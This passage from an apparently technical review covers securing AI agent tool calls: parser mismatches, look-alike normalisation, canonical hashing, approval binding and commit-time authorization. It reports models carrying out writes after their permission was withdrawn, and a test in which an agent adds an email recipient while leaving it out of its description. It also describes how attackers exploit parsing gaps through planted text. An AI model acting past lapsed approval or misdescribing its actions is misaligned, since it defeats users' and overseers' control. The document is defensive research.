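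An attacker must get ambiguous text to both components to exploit a mismatch. A compromised gateway can write it directly, but planted text has to pass through the model. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested ten models in November 2026. None wrote a repeated or disguised field name into the call itself, but the models did copy such names into arguments that contained JSON as text. With one kind of disguised name, a Python check and a Go parser read 82 of 84 replayed calls differently.

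This problem has occurred in shipped software, including in two flaws that have since been fixed. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, MCP's Go SDK ignored capitalization in field names before version 1.3.1, although the protocol requires exact names. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Envoy AI Gateway before version 0.6.0. The gateway also rewrote each message to match how it had parsed it, so a check placed before the gateway could approve one call and the gateway would then send a different one. The parser that MCP's developers adopted for their repair had a different mismatch, which a later version removed, so fixing one mismatch doesn't rule out others.

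### Normalisation and IntentFlow's two bugs

Normalisation, which rewrites values into a standard form before they are compared, can merge values that should stay distinct. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) reports that the Go kit also treated two unusual Unicode characters as the plain letters s and k. OpenClaw's simplified Discord names collided for a similar reason. A check that converts look-alike letters would accept a look-alike of an approved email address. If the tool then receives the look-alike instead of the normalised address, the message goes to the wrong mailbox. The check should either pass on the normalised address or refuse any address that normalisation changes.

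When Ameur and colleagues audited IntentFlow's decision logs, they found one error that treated equal values as different and one that did the reverse. In the first, IntentFlow kept trailing punctuation when it extracted an endpoint's URL from text, so a URL at the end of a sentence included the full stop and no longer matched the real endpoint. A rule that requires an exact match would then reject the correct call.

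The second error was more dangerous. IntentFlow compared a list of recipients as a single string, which let an attacker's address pass if it came after an approved one. The first line below shows how a test can fail in this way, and the second compares the recipients as a set:

```python
approved in ", ".join(recipients)      # passes if the manager is one of several
set(recipients) == {approved}          # passes only if the manager is the only one
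```

Ameur and colleagues fixed both errors and now require strict equality. With the list error, the email would reach a stranger even if the policy, the intent contract and the provenance labels were all correct.

### From parsing to the effect

A safer sequence keeps one version of the call from the first parse to the payment:

1. Parse the call once, including any JSON inside a text argument, and refuse repeated or ambiguous names.
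2. Convert it to a canonical form, meaning a single agreed representation. Keep only the fields in the approved schema and fill in its defaults.
3. Validate that form, not the original text.
4. Compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the tool's name and arguments.
5. Give the tool the same object. If the tool runs in another process, send the canonical form with a cryptographic seal and a call ID.
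6. Immediately before the effect, recompute the hash and check that the approval and the facts behind it still hold.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested the parsing steps against 7,412 crafted inputs. With one pair of parsers and no defence, 361 inputs triggered the attacker's action. With strict schema validation, 352 still did, because they were valid under the schema. When the check parsed the call but forwarded the original text, all 361 still worked. Their shared parse hands the parsed call to the tool. It stopped every attack on each of six parser pairs and blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls. It doesn't check types or handle schemas that offer alternative forms, so a developer still needs a separate validator.

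The canonical form also needs care, because someone must decide which proposals count as equivalent. *Faramesh* (2026) requires each action to have exactly one representation, shared by all equivalent proposals. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman), which defines the usual scheme for JSON, covers few kinds of equivalence. It sorts field names, removes spaces between elements and standardizes the format of numbers, but leaves strings unchanged. An accented letter stored as one character therefore hashes differently from the same letter stored as two. This may block a legitimate call, but it won't cause two different recipients to be treated as the same.

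Numbers are riskier because the scheme limits them to double precision. The order numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992, so two different orders can share a hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing numbers this long as strings.

### What IntentFlow's hash covers

IntentFlow hashes the canonical tool name and arguments before it allows a call, recomputes the hash just before invoking the tool, and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. For example, it refuses a refund call if another component changes AC-310 to AC-999 after the first hash and before the second. Ameur and colleagues say this prevents changes between check and use, but it only protects the call itself, not anything the call refers to.

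A matching hash also doesn't show that the check was right, since the faulty recipient list would have had the same hash both times. It doesn't show that the tool will parse the call the same way either, because IntentFlow computes both hashes from its own parse. If the agent submits the approved refund twice, the hash matches both times, so the match doesn't reveal the duplicate.

*Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes a token that binds the user, the agent, the session, and the approval's scope and expiry, as well as the call. European payment rules require a payer's authentication code to be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply that standard to agents. They audited ten agent runtimes and could measure this binding in eight. In four of those, a stored history or software around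 the call could change what ran after approval.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway builds the approval screen from the canonical call, has the user's phone sign that call's hash, and runs only the stored copy. The source of the text on the screen matters as much as the signature. In one test, an agent added a recipient to an email and left it out of its description. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused when they saw the gateway's version. The test didn't include people, who may overlook a recipient that a model notices.

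### Context-to-execution integrity

A call can have acceptable arguments and still lack permission to happen, or to happen again. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes a check called CXI that requires three kinds of authority for the same action:

- **Fields:** each protected argument has a source that the policy allows to set it.
- **Effect:** trusted code has approved what the tool will do with the content, such as the exact change a patch makes to a repository.
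- **Invocation:** the agent has permission to make this call now, including any retry.

CXI records all three in a manifest, together with the user, the policy version and the state of the trusted data. Before the tool runs, CXI uses up a single-use permission that matches the manifest. For example, a coding agent may take a file path from an error log once trusted code has validated it for that one field. The log's contents cannot determine which tool runs or whether the change is approved. If someone applies the approved patch to a different version of the repository, the manifest no longer matches and the call fails. In Dana's case, a second identical refund would fail because the first had used up the permission.

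In 400 coding episodes with live models, nothing unauthorized reached a tool, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. In the other 169 episodes, CXI couldn't parse the output in 73, the call's effect wasn't authorized in 61, and an authorized call didn't accomplish the task in 35. CXI also admitted 204 calls during 720 AgentDojo episodes, and again nothing unauthorized ran. These results show that the gate applied its policies correctly, but they don't show that the policies were complete. An initial audit of the policies for 24 tools produced 18 findings, including content that could change a tool's effect but that nobody had marked as such.

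Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that CXI can judge whether an authorized action is wise, or that it can guarantee an outside service acts only once. A payment provider, for example, would have to recognize repeated requests itself.

### When permission lapses before the effect

Permission can end before the action it allowed takes place. If a manager approves Dana's refund at noon and withdraws the approval at 12:05, a payment at 12:06 is unauthorized, but the money has still been sent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose vendor is then blocked. The invoice number and amount haven't changed, so a hash of the call still matches, but the approval should no longer count.

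Security engineers call the gap between checking a value and using it "time of check to time of use". Agents create many of these gaps because they read something in one tool call and act on it in a later one. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, judged that 56 of 66 multi-step AgentDojo tasks had a possible gap of this kind. They combined pairs of tools to remove the model's step between the check and the action. This cut the average gap in one environment from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, though a value can still change in that time. With all their defences together, the share of runs containing such a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%.

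*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 advisories for fixed vulnerabilities in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval never covered what ran, for example because the approval screen left out some of a command's arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, the agent ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved running it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample shows that these failures occur but not how common they are.

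### Commit-time authorization

The proposed remedy, commit-time authorization, places the decisive check at the last point where the system can still stop the effect. The component that makes the change must find a complete justification: a live approval, current facts, any required earlier steps, a match with the exact effect, and a permitted route. It must check this justification and make the change in a single operation, so that nothing can happen in between.

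All parts of the justification must belong together. Suppose a manager approves the refund when the order record is at version 7. The record changes to version 8, and a second manager approves that version but then withdraws. The first approval is still live, and the second names the current version, so a check that tests these facts separately would pass, although no live approval covers version 8. If $J$ is a justification and $s$ is one of the required parts, the rule is

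$$\exists J\;\forall s:\ \text{valid}(J,s), \qquad\text{not}\qquad \forall s\;\exists J:\ \text{valid}(J,s).$$

The first formula requires one justification with every part valid. The second allows the parts to come from different justifications.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether models would notice a change themselves. The instructions permitted a write only while the approval and its conditions still held, and the environment changed one of them during the task. The table shows how often the agent completed an unauthorized write when no further check protected the service:

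| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but a notice can't help if the approval lapses after the model's last turn. This can happen with LangChain's approval feature, which runs an approved call without rechecking the facts the approval was based on. In tests that changed those facts just before execution, LangChain applied all 28 writes even though they were no longer authorized, while the protected version refused them all.

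Ordinary benchmarks can miss this failure. Four of the models each completed three customer-service tasks after the environment had withdrawn permission, and the official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit because it checked only the final state of the database.

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, selects a justification before the final check. Services that performed the whole check themselves were just as safe, so the shop could write the rule into the transaction that releases the refund. CommitGate took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler authorizer, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

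If the approval and the order record belong to different services, no single transaction covers both. The approval service can instead issue a single-use reservation for the exact refund, and the order service consumes that reservation when it makes the change. A manager who withdraws approval after the reservation is issued may be too late to stop the refund, because the reservation remains valid until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes more legitimate refunds fail on slow connections.

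Strict binding to a record's version also blocks harmless work. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals out of date. In the LangChain tests, a change to a field the agent had never read blocked a write. The shop should therefore tie the approval to the account, the amount and the order's refund status, so that a colleague who corrects a delivery address doesn't cancel Dana's refund.
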